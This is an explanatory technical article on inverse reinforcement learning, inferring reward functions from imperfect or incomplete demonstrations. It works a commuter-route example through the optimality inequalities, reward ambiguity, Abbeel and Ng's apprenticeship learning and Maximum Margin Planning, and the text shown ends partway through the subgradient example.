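# Inverse reinforcement learning from incomplete and suboptimal observations

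## The problem and the ways observations fall short

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how desirable it is to that agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL is called inverse because it infers the reward function from the behaviour.

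Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to inverse optimal control in control theory, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it and suggested using it to learn a skill from someone who has it or to find out what a natural system is optimising. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

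The problem has since acquired a third use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans explain that human values cannot be observed directly, but server logs, videos and history books hold plentiful records of behaviour, which is evidence of what people want. However, people also forget things, put things off and act on information that nobody wrote down. A system that treats every act as a fully informed, considered choice will therefore infer wants that people do not have.

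### Inferring a reward and copying actions

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to learn from a demonstrator. It copies the demonstrator by fitting a function from recorded situations to the actions taken in them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare it with IRL on a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no example to follow at a junction the demonstrator never visited. Small errors tend to carry it into such places, where it makes more of them. An IRL system instead looks for what the demonstrator's routes have in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, and can then plan through streets the demonstrator never used. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy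 useless, while the reward function still applies.

For this flexibility, IRL needs some assumption about how well the demonstrator acts. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that copying needs no such assumption. To infer a reward from actions, the learner needs a behavioural model, which describes how the demonstrator turns a reward function into actions. The textbook model is that the demonstrator always picks the best action.

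### The formal pieces

Most work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a bundle of five things:

(S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward function. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

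A policy is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s)

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward r that arrives t steps from now is worth

γᵗ r

today, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its size. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

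where E is the average over all the ways events might turn out. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Searching over every possible reward function is hopeless in all but tiny problems, so the learner usually assumes a structure. The common choice is a list of features φ, measured properties of a state or action, with a weight w for the importance of each:

R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

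The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. The feature expectation of a policy is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum, and the value becomes V(π) = w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectation μ therefore have the same value for any weights. The learner can also estimate μ without knowing w, by averaging over recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

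Arora and Doshi define IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's policy or a set of trajectories, given the MDP without its reward function R. They assume that the learner observes every trajectory perfectly. Choosing the best explanation also requires a further criterion, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including the one that is zero everywhere.

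### A commuter and three routes

A small example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A commuter drives to work by one of three routes, and a navigation app has logged 100 trips. Each route has separate scores for speed and quiet.

| Route | Speed | Quiet | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Park Road | 1 | 2 | 72 |
| Back Street | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Each trip is a single decision, with one state (at home, about to leave) and three actions. Nothing follows the choice, so discounting has no effect. The reward for a route is the weight on speed times its speed score, plus the weight on quiet times its quiet score. The commuter's average scores over the log are 0.18 × 3 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.26 for speed and 0.72 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.54 for quiet, so the estimated feature expectation is (1.26, 1.54). The task is to infer the weights from these choices.

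Knowing the weights would also make it possible to evaluate new routes. Suppose the town opens a tunnel that scores (2, 1). Anyone who knew the weights could rank it against the other three routes, but the shares 18, 72 and 10 don't show how the commuter would value it. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that did this on a large scale. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

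The commuter left from the same recorded state every morning but took three different routes. Park Road is faster and quieter than Back Street, so a commuter who likes speed and quiet at all has no reason to take Back Street, yet this one took it ten times. Either the log leaves something out or the commuter does not always choose well.

### Incomplete records

A record can fall short in four ways, which call for different remedies.

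Steps are hidden, or occluded, when the learner has no record of part of the demonstration. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car about to merge onto a freeway. Its sensors detect another car only within a certain range, and vehicles in between may block the view. Occlusion can also hide part of an action. A robot working next to a fruit picker can see the picker's hand but can't tell how much force it applies. In the commuter example, steps are hidden during a week when the phone is off. The learner can usually tell that something is missing because the sequence has a gap.

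Noisy sensing records every step, but some of the records are wrong. If the Highway and Park Road run side by side for a mile, the app may log one for the other, so some of the 18 recorded Highway trips may have been on Park Road. Arora and Doshi cover both occlusion and noise in one extended definition, which allows state-action pairs to be missing or to differ from what the demonstrator did.

An unrecorded variable is something the demonstrator knew and acted on that the data do not contain. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the state in two parts, (x, x̃). The demonstrator acts on both parts, but the dataset contains only x. For example, the commuter might listen to a traffic report that the log does not record. This is worse than occlusion because each line of the log looks complete, so nothing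 shows that the traffic report is missing.

Finally, the demonstrator may see only part of the state. Benac and colleagues distinguish this from an unrecorded variable, because here the demonstrator lacked the missing information too. The commuter sets off down the Highway without knowing about the accident at the second exit. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café, unaware that it has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. The formal model for such a demonstrator is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The learner may have information the demonstrator lacked, and has to ignore it when interpreting the demonstrator's choice.

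Real records combine these faults. Steinhardt and Evans imagine learning from a video of two pilots. The video shows little of the aircraft's state and often skips forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the co-pilot.

### Suboptimal behaviour

The other half of the trouble lies with the demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, measure it by the suboptimality gap, the best achievable value minus the value the demonstrator's policy achieves:

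gap(π) = max V(π′) − V(π), with the maximum over all policies π′

The gap depends on the reward function, which the learner does not have, so the same hundred trips can look nearly faultless or poor. If the commuter gives speed and quiet a weight of 1 each, the best route scores 3 and the logged trips average 2.80, a gap of 0.20. Doubling the weight on speed raises the best score to 6 and the average to 4.06, a gap of 1.94.

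The learner also needs to know why the demonstrator falls short, which it cannot infer from the size of the gap alone. The mildest reason is random slips, as when the commuter means to take Park Road but misses the turning. These slips do not consistently favor one wrong route, so over many trips the commuter should still take the preferred route more often than any other. Learners often represent such slips with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability.

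Limited skill or knowledge produces errors that repeat. A driver who is nervous about merging avoids the Highway every day, so the log looks just like that of someone who does not care about speed, and collecting more data of this kind only strengthens the wrong conclusion. Kim and colleagues mention robot operators of uneven proficiency and the human raters whose judgements train language models. They trace imperfect demonstrations to limited skill, resource constraints or data corruption. Corruption is really a fault in the record, and its place in this list shows how easily faults in the record are confused with faults in the behaviour. Limited knowledge is also hard to separate from a partial view of the state. It helps to keep "partial view" for someone who acts sensibly on what they can see at the time, and "limited knowledge" for someone who has the wrong idea of how the world works,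 such as a patient who takes a useless drug because they believe it helps.

Systematic bias pushes choices away from the demonstrator's own goals in a predictable direction. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about the task but leaves it to the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on the same choices. One allowed only for random noise, and after Alice had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the immediate present far too much weight, and never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

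### Telling a bad record from a bad choice

Except when actions tie exactly, each state in an MDP has one best action, so an optimal demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Real people's actions vary even in the same state, so at least one of the textbook assumptions must be wrong, but we cannot tell which one from the variation alone.

Rawat and Rust show the extent of the ambiguity by comparing IRL with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. In the econometric models, people always choose the best action, but their choices vary with circumstances that the analyst cannot see. The IRL methods they compare instead attribute the variation to the agent's built-in preference for mixing actions. Under each field's standard assumptions, the choice probabilities are identical, so no amount of choice data can show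 which explanation is correct.

Benac and colleagues give a medical example. Treatment A suits the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B suits the rest. Doctors check blood pressure and prescribe correctly, but the dataset omits it. Conventional IRL may then infer that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors are acting suboptimally. The data are equally consistent with every doctor being right and the reason for choosing A being missing. Which explanation an analyst leans towards depends on whether they trust the data collection or the doctors more. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, so they lean towards the missing variable.

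A system that accepts the error account will recommend B for everybody, and so give the wrong treatment to one patient in four. The commuter's app involves the same choice with lower stakes. It should suggest Park Road every morning if the 28 trips on other routes were mistakes, but if those trips were responses to the traffic report, that suggestion would be wrong on more than a quarter of days. Another thousand trips in the same proportions would not help settle which explanation is right, but logging the traffic or asking the commuter might.

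## Optimality inequalities and linear reward functions

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used the strictest behavioural model, in which the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and worked out which reward functions are compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. If such a commuter takes Park Road every day, Park Road must be at least as good as the other two routes. Their method turns that observation into a list of inequalities.

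### From a single deviation to a matrix inequality

When a decision has several steps, "at least as good" has to cover what happens afterwards. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy π from there on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of following π from s′. If π(s) is the action that the demonstrator takes in s, then π is optimal exactly when

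Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

This only rules out gains from a single deviation, but that is enough to make π optimal. If a plan departs from π twice, the second departure gains nothing, so we can replace it with π's action without losing value. The remaining departure gains nothing either. The same argument removes any finite number of departures, and if there are infinitely many, discounting makes the very distant ones negligible.

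The condition still contains V, which depends on the unknown reward. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out the steps that remove it, before extending the condition to demonstrators who act on beliefs. Write V as a column with one number per state. R_π is the column of rewards for the demonstrator's own actions, and T_π is the table of transition probabilities under those actions. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

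V = R_π + γ T_π V, which gives V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ R_π

where I is the identity matrix. Let R_a and T_a be the same objects for taking action a in every state. Substituting V into the condition gives

R_π − R_a + γ (T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ R_π ≥ 0 for every action a

R_π − R_a is the immediate reward that the demonstrator would give up by deviating, and the remaining term is the difference in later rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, R_π and R_a cancel, and the condition takes the form in which Ng and Russell stated it:

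(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Only the reward is unknown here. In each row, a fixed weighted sum of the unknown rewards must be at least zero, so the constraints are linear. Standard software handles thousands of such constraints at once. A grid of 256 squares with five possible moves produces 256 × 4 = 1,024 constraints, because the chosen move in each square is compared with the other four.

The commuter's problem, a single decision, produces two:

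- Park Road against the Highway: w_speed + 2w_quiet ≥ 3w_speed, so w_quiet ≥ w_speed
- Park Road against Back Street: w_speed + 2w_quiet ≥ w_quiet, so w_quiet ≥ −w_speed

Together the inequalities give |w_speed| ≤ w_quiet. A commuter who always takes Park Road likes quiet at least as strongly as they like or dislike speed, but the log doesn't show whether they like speed.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

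Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies every inequality because it makes all policies equally good. More data cannot remove these solutions, because the inequalities already assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a commuter with weights (0.5, 1) behaves the same as one with weights (5, 10).

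Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. Every Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in that state, so their ranking does not change. They also proved that no other kind of addition preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

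Suppose the app treats Park Road as two legs with a petrol station between them. The station has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The leg that arrives at the station gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. The leg that leaves it loses 10, which is discounted to 9 at the start of the trip because it comes one step later. The route's total is unchanged, but a reader of the learned reward would think that the commuter likes driving to the petrol station and dislikes leaving it.

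This does no harm while the app plans on the same roads, but it causes problems when the environment changes, because learners usually attach rewards to a state and an action. If a new bypass takes the first leg straight to work, that leg keeps its extra 9 points and nothing offsets them. Shaping can therefore spoil the main advantage of learning a reward, which is that it should carry over to new situations.

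A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. Even then, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards of situations the demonstrator never enters remain undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

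Another response is to keep all the candidate rewards. *Offline Inverse RL* credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with recasting the problem as computing the whole feasible reward set, and Kim and colleagues have extended that idea to suboptimal demonstrators. Even a large feasible set can still settle some comparisons. The planned tunnel scores (2, 1), so its reward minus Park Road's is w_speed − w_quiet, which is never positive when |w_speed| ≤ w_quiet. Park Road therefore ranks at least as high as the tunnel under every pair of weights that fits the log. Whether the tunnel beats Back Street depends on the sign of w_speed, which the log doesn't determine. In the terms of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), only the comparison with Park Road tolerates the ambiguity.

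### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell wanted a single reward function, so they added two preferences. The demonstrator's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the reward should be zero in most states. For a known policy in a finite problem, their first algorithm solves

maximize Σ [ Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a) ] − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over states, and the maximum covers every action except the demonstrator's. The reward must satisfy the optimality inequalities and stay between −Rmax and Rmax. Without these bounds, scaling up the reward could increase the margins indefinitely.

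The number λ sets how heavily the program penalizes non-zero rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a threshold above which the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a value just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that still distinguishes between actions.

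Choi and Kim changed the first preference. They added up the margins over all the alternative actions, because they found that the margin over the next-best action may fail when several policies are optimal. The two rules disagree about the commuter who always takes Park Road. With each weight between −1 and 1, Ng and Russell's rule picks weights of 1/3 for speed and 1 for quiet, which put Park Road 4/3 ahead of both other routes. Under Choi and Kim's rule the total margin is

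(2w_quiet − 2w_speed) + (w_speed + w_quiet) = 3w_quiet − w_speed

which is largest at (−1, 1). The Highway scores so high on speed that penalising speed is the cheapest way to increase the total. The result is a commuter who dislikes speed and for whom Park Road and Back Street tie at a reward of 1. Adding a penalty of λ on the size of the weights changes the answer again.

| Rule | Speed | Quiet | Implied attitude to speed |
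|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over the next-best route, λ = 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Mild liking |
| Sum of margins, λ below 1 | −1 | 1 | Strong dislike |
| Sum of margins, λ between 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | Indifference |
| Sum of margins, λ above 3 | 0 | 0 | Indifference to everything |

All four answers satisfy the inequalities. They differ because of the analyst's rule, so the sign of the speed weight is not a finding about the commuter.

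Ng and Russell first tried the program on a 5 × 5 grid. According to Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later re-implementation, the agent had to get from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The re-implementation recovered a reward close to the true one. Zhu and colleagues solved a 16 × 16 grid in 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. The best policy under their recovered reward chose the same move as the true optimal policy in 94% of squares. The inequalities guarantee that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are presumably squares where two moves tie, as Park Road and Back Street did.

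### Linear rewards for large state spaces

A learner cannot estimate a separate reward for every state when the states are continuous, such as the position and speed of a car. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore uses the linear form R = w·φ, which has only k unknown weights, one for each feature. A linear reward also applies to states that the demonstrator never visited, if the learner can measure their features.

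There is still an inequality for every state and action, which means infinitely many. Ng and Russell imposed them only on a large finite sample of states. They also had to allow violations. With a limited set of features, as Shao and Er (2012), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning techniques*, point out, there may be no reward except zero that makes the observed policy optimal. The second algorithm therefore scores each inequality instead of insisting on it. If x is the demonstrator's margin over another action, the score is

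p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and 2x if x < 0

so a violation costs twice as much as an equal margin earns. The program takes the worst score in each sampled state, adds these up and looks for the weights between −1 and 1 that give the highest total.

They tested this on the mountain-car task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car got there. The learner could build its reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and according to Shaz-5, the result captured the structure of the true reward. These functions suited the task well because the true reward depends only on whether the car has reached a certain position.

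### When a relevant feature is missing

A linear reward can explain behaviour only through the features it includes. Suppose the navigation app had recorded speed but not quiet. Park Road's speed score is 1, between the Highway's 3 and Back Street's 0, so nobody who cared only about speed would choose it, whether they liked speed or disliked it. With w as the weight on speed, the two inequalities become w ≥ 3w and w ≥ 0, and only w = 0 satisfies both. The learner has failed to explain the choice of Park Road, but the zero weight is a sign that something is missing.

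Often there is no warning. Imagine another commuter, who takes Back Street every day because their child's nursery is there. The app records speed and quiet for each route but knows nothing about nurseries. For Back Street to be the best route, the weights must satisfy

w_speed + w_quiet ≤ 0 and w_quiet ≥ 3w_speed

Every non-zero solution has a negative weight on speed. The learner therefore infers that this commuter dislikes driving fast, even though the record is complete and the behaviour is sensible. As a result, it will recommend Back Street even on Saturdays, when the nursery is closed.

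Arenz (2013) warns that when the true reward is nonlinear, a linear approximation may be too inaccurate to plan with, especially if the right features are not known. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaces the weighted sum with a flexible function and also learns how relevant each feature is. This helps when the reward combines recorded features in a complicated way, such as when a commuter values quiet only up to a point. It can't account for the nursery, because the function still depends only on speed and quiet.

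### Learning from trajectories

The first two algorithms need the demonstrator's whole policy, including what they would do in states they never reached. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only trajectories. It estimates the demonstrator's feature expectation μ from them and compares the resulting value, w·μ, with the values of other policies, starting with a random one. A linear program finds the weights that maximise

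Σ p( V(demonstrator) − V(πᵢ) )

over the policies πᵢ collected so far, with the same doubled penalty. The algorithm works out the best policy for the new weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the reward is satisfactory. Abbeel and Ng later built on this loop to match the demonstrator's features directly.

Ng and Russell tested the third algorithm on a continuous version of their small grid. The agent moved 0.2 units at a time, with some noise, across a 1-by-1 square. The true reward was 1 in a corner region and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable. Each round of the algorithm requires solving an ordinary planning problem from scratch. A lecture from Brown University (2024) calls the algorithm an important first step but not very practical or efficient. All three experiments used demonstrators that were optimal by design, so they do not show how well the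 methods work when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

The original commuter took the Highway 18 times, Park Road 72 times and Back Street 10 times. If every trip was optimal, all three routes must tie for best. A tie between Park Road and the Highway requires w_speed = w_quiet, and a tie between Park Road and Back Street requires w_speed = −w_quiet. Only zero weights satisfy both, so the exact inequalities recover no preferences from the log. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same outcome for an animal that pursues several conflicting subgoals in turn. They remedy this by cutting the record into stretches and fitting a separate reward to each, which requires knowing where one subgoal ends and the next begins. This would not help with the commuter, whose trips conflict even though each is a single decision.

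The third algorithm does return an answer for this log. The commuter's average scores are 1.26 for speed and 1.54 for quiet. Suppose the collection contains the three policies of always taking the same route. The margins are then

- over always taking the Highway: −1.74w_speed + 1.54w_quiet
- over always taking Park Road: 0.26w_speed − 0.46w_quiet
- over always taking Back Street: 1.26w_speed + 0.54w_quiet

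With the doubled penalty, the best weights are about (0.89, 1), which describe a commuter who likes speed nearly as much as quiet. Choi and Kim note that Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically, and the weights depend on it. A factor of 1.5 gives about (−0.43, 1), which describes a commuter who dislikes speed. Both sets of weights make Park Road the best of the three existing routes, but the first gives the tunnel a reward of 2.77 and the second only 0.14, well below Back Street's 1.

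The penalty lets the program tolerate the commuter's mistakes but does not model how they arise, so the data give no basis for choosing one factor over another. Ng and Russell left this problem open. According to Mittal's (2023) summary, their paper's closing questions include noise in the demonstrator's choices and partially observable environments. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still formulates IRL with the optimality inequalities, adding slack variables that let the demonstrator violate an inequality subject to a penalty.

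## Maximum-margin methods

A maximum-margin method chooses the reward under which the demonstrator beats the best alternative policy by the widest margin. Ng and Russell's linear programs already favoured large margins, but they capped each weight separately. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, capped the length of the whole weight vector instead:

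‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₖ²) ≤ 1

If we plot each policy as a point at its feature expectation μ, this cap makes the widest margin equal to the distance from the demonstrator's point to the nearest mixture of the alternatives, and the weights point along the line joining the two. A support vector machine, a standard tool for sorting data into two classes, solves the same problem to find the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin.

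For a commuter who drives down Park Road every day, the margin over the Highway is 2w_quiet − 2w_speed, and the margin over Back Street is w_speed + w_quiet. Among weights of length 1, the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which happens at w_quiet = 3w_speed. This gives w_speed = 0.32 and w_quiet = 0.95, and Park Road then scores 1.26 more than either other route. Ng and Russell's rule gave the same ratio without a penalty, so the new cap does not change the ratio in this case.

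The maximum-margin idea is still in use. Kim and colleagues keep a set of feasible rewards and choose as its representative the one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately weak baseline policy, such as acting at random, by the largest margin.

### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Three routes are easy to compare, but a grid of 256 squares with five moves has 5²⁵⁶ deterministic policies. Abbeel and Ng therefore keep the loop of Ng and Russell's third algorithm, which builds up the list of alternatives as it goes, but they change how it chooses the weights and when it stops:

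1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectation μ_E by averaging over the recorded trajectories.
2. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectation.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that maximise the demonstrator's smallest margin t over the policies found so far.
4. Stop if t is at most ε, a tolerance set in advance.
5. Otherwise, plan: compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

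The cap on length makes step 3 a quadratic program, which is harder to solve than a linear one. Abbeel and Ng's second version replaces it with a projection that needs only simple arithmetic. The algorithm keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectation. In each round, it draws a line from μ̄ to the newest policy's feature expectation, moves μ̄ to the point on that line closest to μ_E, and sets the weights to μ_E − μ̄.

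The result is a list of policies. A person can inspect them and choose one, or the learner can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it to the end. The feature expectation of a mixture is the weighted average of its policies' feature expectations, so the learner looks for the weights that bring this average closest to μ_E. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the loop as a game between a player who looks for a linear test that tells the demonstrator from the learner and a player who looks for behaviour that passes the test.

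For the 100 logged trips, μ_E is (1.26, 1.54). Starting from a policy of always taking Back Street, the quadratic version runs as follows:

| Round | Weights (speed, quiet) | Margin t | Route added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.92, 0.39) | 1.37 | Highway |
| 2 | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.91 | Park Road |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | None |

By round 3 the list contains all three routes, and the commuter's point lies inside the triangle they form. The only mixture that reaches that point is 18% Highway, 72% Park Road and 10% Back Street. The learner therefore reproduces the log exactly, including the ten trips on Back Street, which is slower and noisier than Park Road. The projection version approaches the same point more gradually, and its distances from it in the first four rounds are 1.37, 0.91, 0.27 and 0.16.

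The weights in round 3 are zero because, under any nonzero weights, at least one route scores higher than the commuter's average. Gammelli and colleagues warn that this can happen when the demonstrator is suboptimal. The app can still imitate the commuter, but it has no final reward for ranking the new tunnel.

### Why close features imply close value

Abbeel and Ng's aim was to perform as well as the demonstrator, which does not require the true reward. Suppose that reward is w*·φ, where the absolute values of the weights w* add up to at most 1, and suppose the learner has found a policy π whose feature expectation is within ε of μ_E. Then

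|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E|
= |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)|
≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖
≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first line holds because a policy's value is the dot product of its feature expectation and the weights. The third holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The last holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

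The argument holds for every w* at once, so the learner does not need to know which one is correct. It also does not require the demonstrator to be optimal. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount they miss in any state.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

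where k is the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To be within ε of the demonstrator with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

trajectories. The commuter has two features and a single decision, so k = 2 and γ = 0. An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence then calls for about 1,750 trips, far more than the 100 in the log. This is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed much less data.

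### Grid and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first test was a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The demonstrator was optimal. With one feature per region, the learner came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories. Abbeel and Ng compared the learner with three simpler methods, one of which repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere. All three needed far more data, and the two that applied one rule across a whole region never matched the learner's performance. The projection version converged slightly faster than the quadratic version.

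The second test used a simulated highway on which the learner's car always moved faster than the traffic. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them intentionally dangerous. The learner used 15 features that described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

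| Style | Collision feature, demonstrator | Collision feature, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The last two drivers collided equally often, but one wanted to hit cars and the other only wanted to stay in the middle lane. The learned weights reflect this difference. For the middle-lane driver, the weight on collisions is tiny compared with the weight of 0.8126 on the middle lane.

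The weights are less reliable in finer detail. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the learned weights for the two lanes are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077 respectively. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The driving test also had no true reward to compare them with, so it measures only imitation.

### Maximum Margin Planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to teach a robot to plan paths across one map from example paths drawn on another. They tried to predict what the demonstrator would do and did not assume that a true reward exists.

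Their first change was to the margin. A path that differs from the demonstrator's by one square may be nearly as good, while one on the other side of the map should look much worse. They define a loss Lᵢ(y), which measures how far an alternative path y departs from the i-th demonstrated path yᵢ. A simple choice is the number of squares on y that the demonstrator did not visit. The demonstrated path then has to win by at least the loss:

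w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every alternative path y

Here f(y) is the total of each feature along the path. The term ζᵢ ≥ 0 is a slack variable, the amount by which example i may miss its target. The learner then minimises

(average of the ζᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

so it can violate a constraint at a price. Small weights now take the place of the fixed cap, with λ setting how strongly the learner prefers them.

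The analyst chooses the loss, and this choice affects the inferred weights. *Learning from Failures* (2025) points out that the size of a constant margin is arbitrary, because the weights can grow or shrink to match. However, the relative sizes of the losses do matter. For the commuter who always takes Park Road, a loss of 1 for each of the other routes gives weights of (0.25, 0.75). Raising the loss for the Highway alone to 2 changes the weights to (0, 1), which describes a commuter who does not care about speed.

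### The subgradient update

There is one constraint for every possible path, but only the hardest one determines the slack:

ζᵢ = max over y of [ w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y) ] − w·f(yᵢ)

An ordinary path planner can find this maximum if it receives a bonus for every square the demonstrator avoided. Let y* be the path it returns. The learner then shifts the weights towards the demonstrator's features and away from those of y*:

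w ← w − α [ f(y*) − f(yᵢ) + λw ]

with a small step size α, averaging over the examples if there are several. The bracket is a subgradient, the equivalent of a slope for a function with corners. The objective is convex, so it has no false minima. Ratliff and colleagues showed that a small constant step size brings the weights quickly to the neighbourhood of the minimum, while steps that shrink over time reach the minimum itself, but more slowly.

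Suppose the app starts with weights of 1 on speed and 0.5 on quiet, which give the Highway the highest score, and then records the commuter taking Park Road. Let the loss be 1 for any route other than the commuter's, α = 0.1 and λ = 0. The Highway's features minus Park Road's are (2, −2), so each update subtracts 0.2 from the weight on speed and adds 0.2 to the weight on quiet.

| Weights | Park Road | Highway plus loss | Back Street plus loss |
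|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| (0.4, 1.1) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

In the third row, Park Road already scores higher than the Highway, 2.4 to 1.8, but not by the required margin of 1, so the learner makes one more update and then stops.

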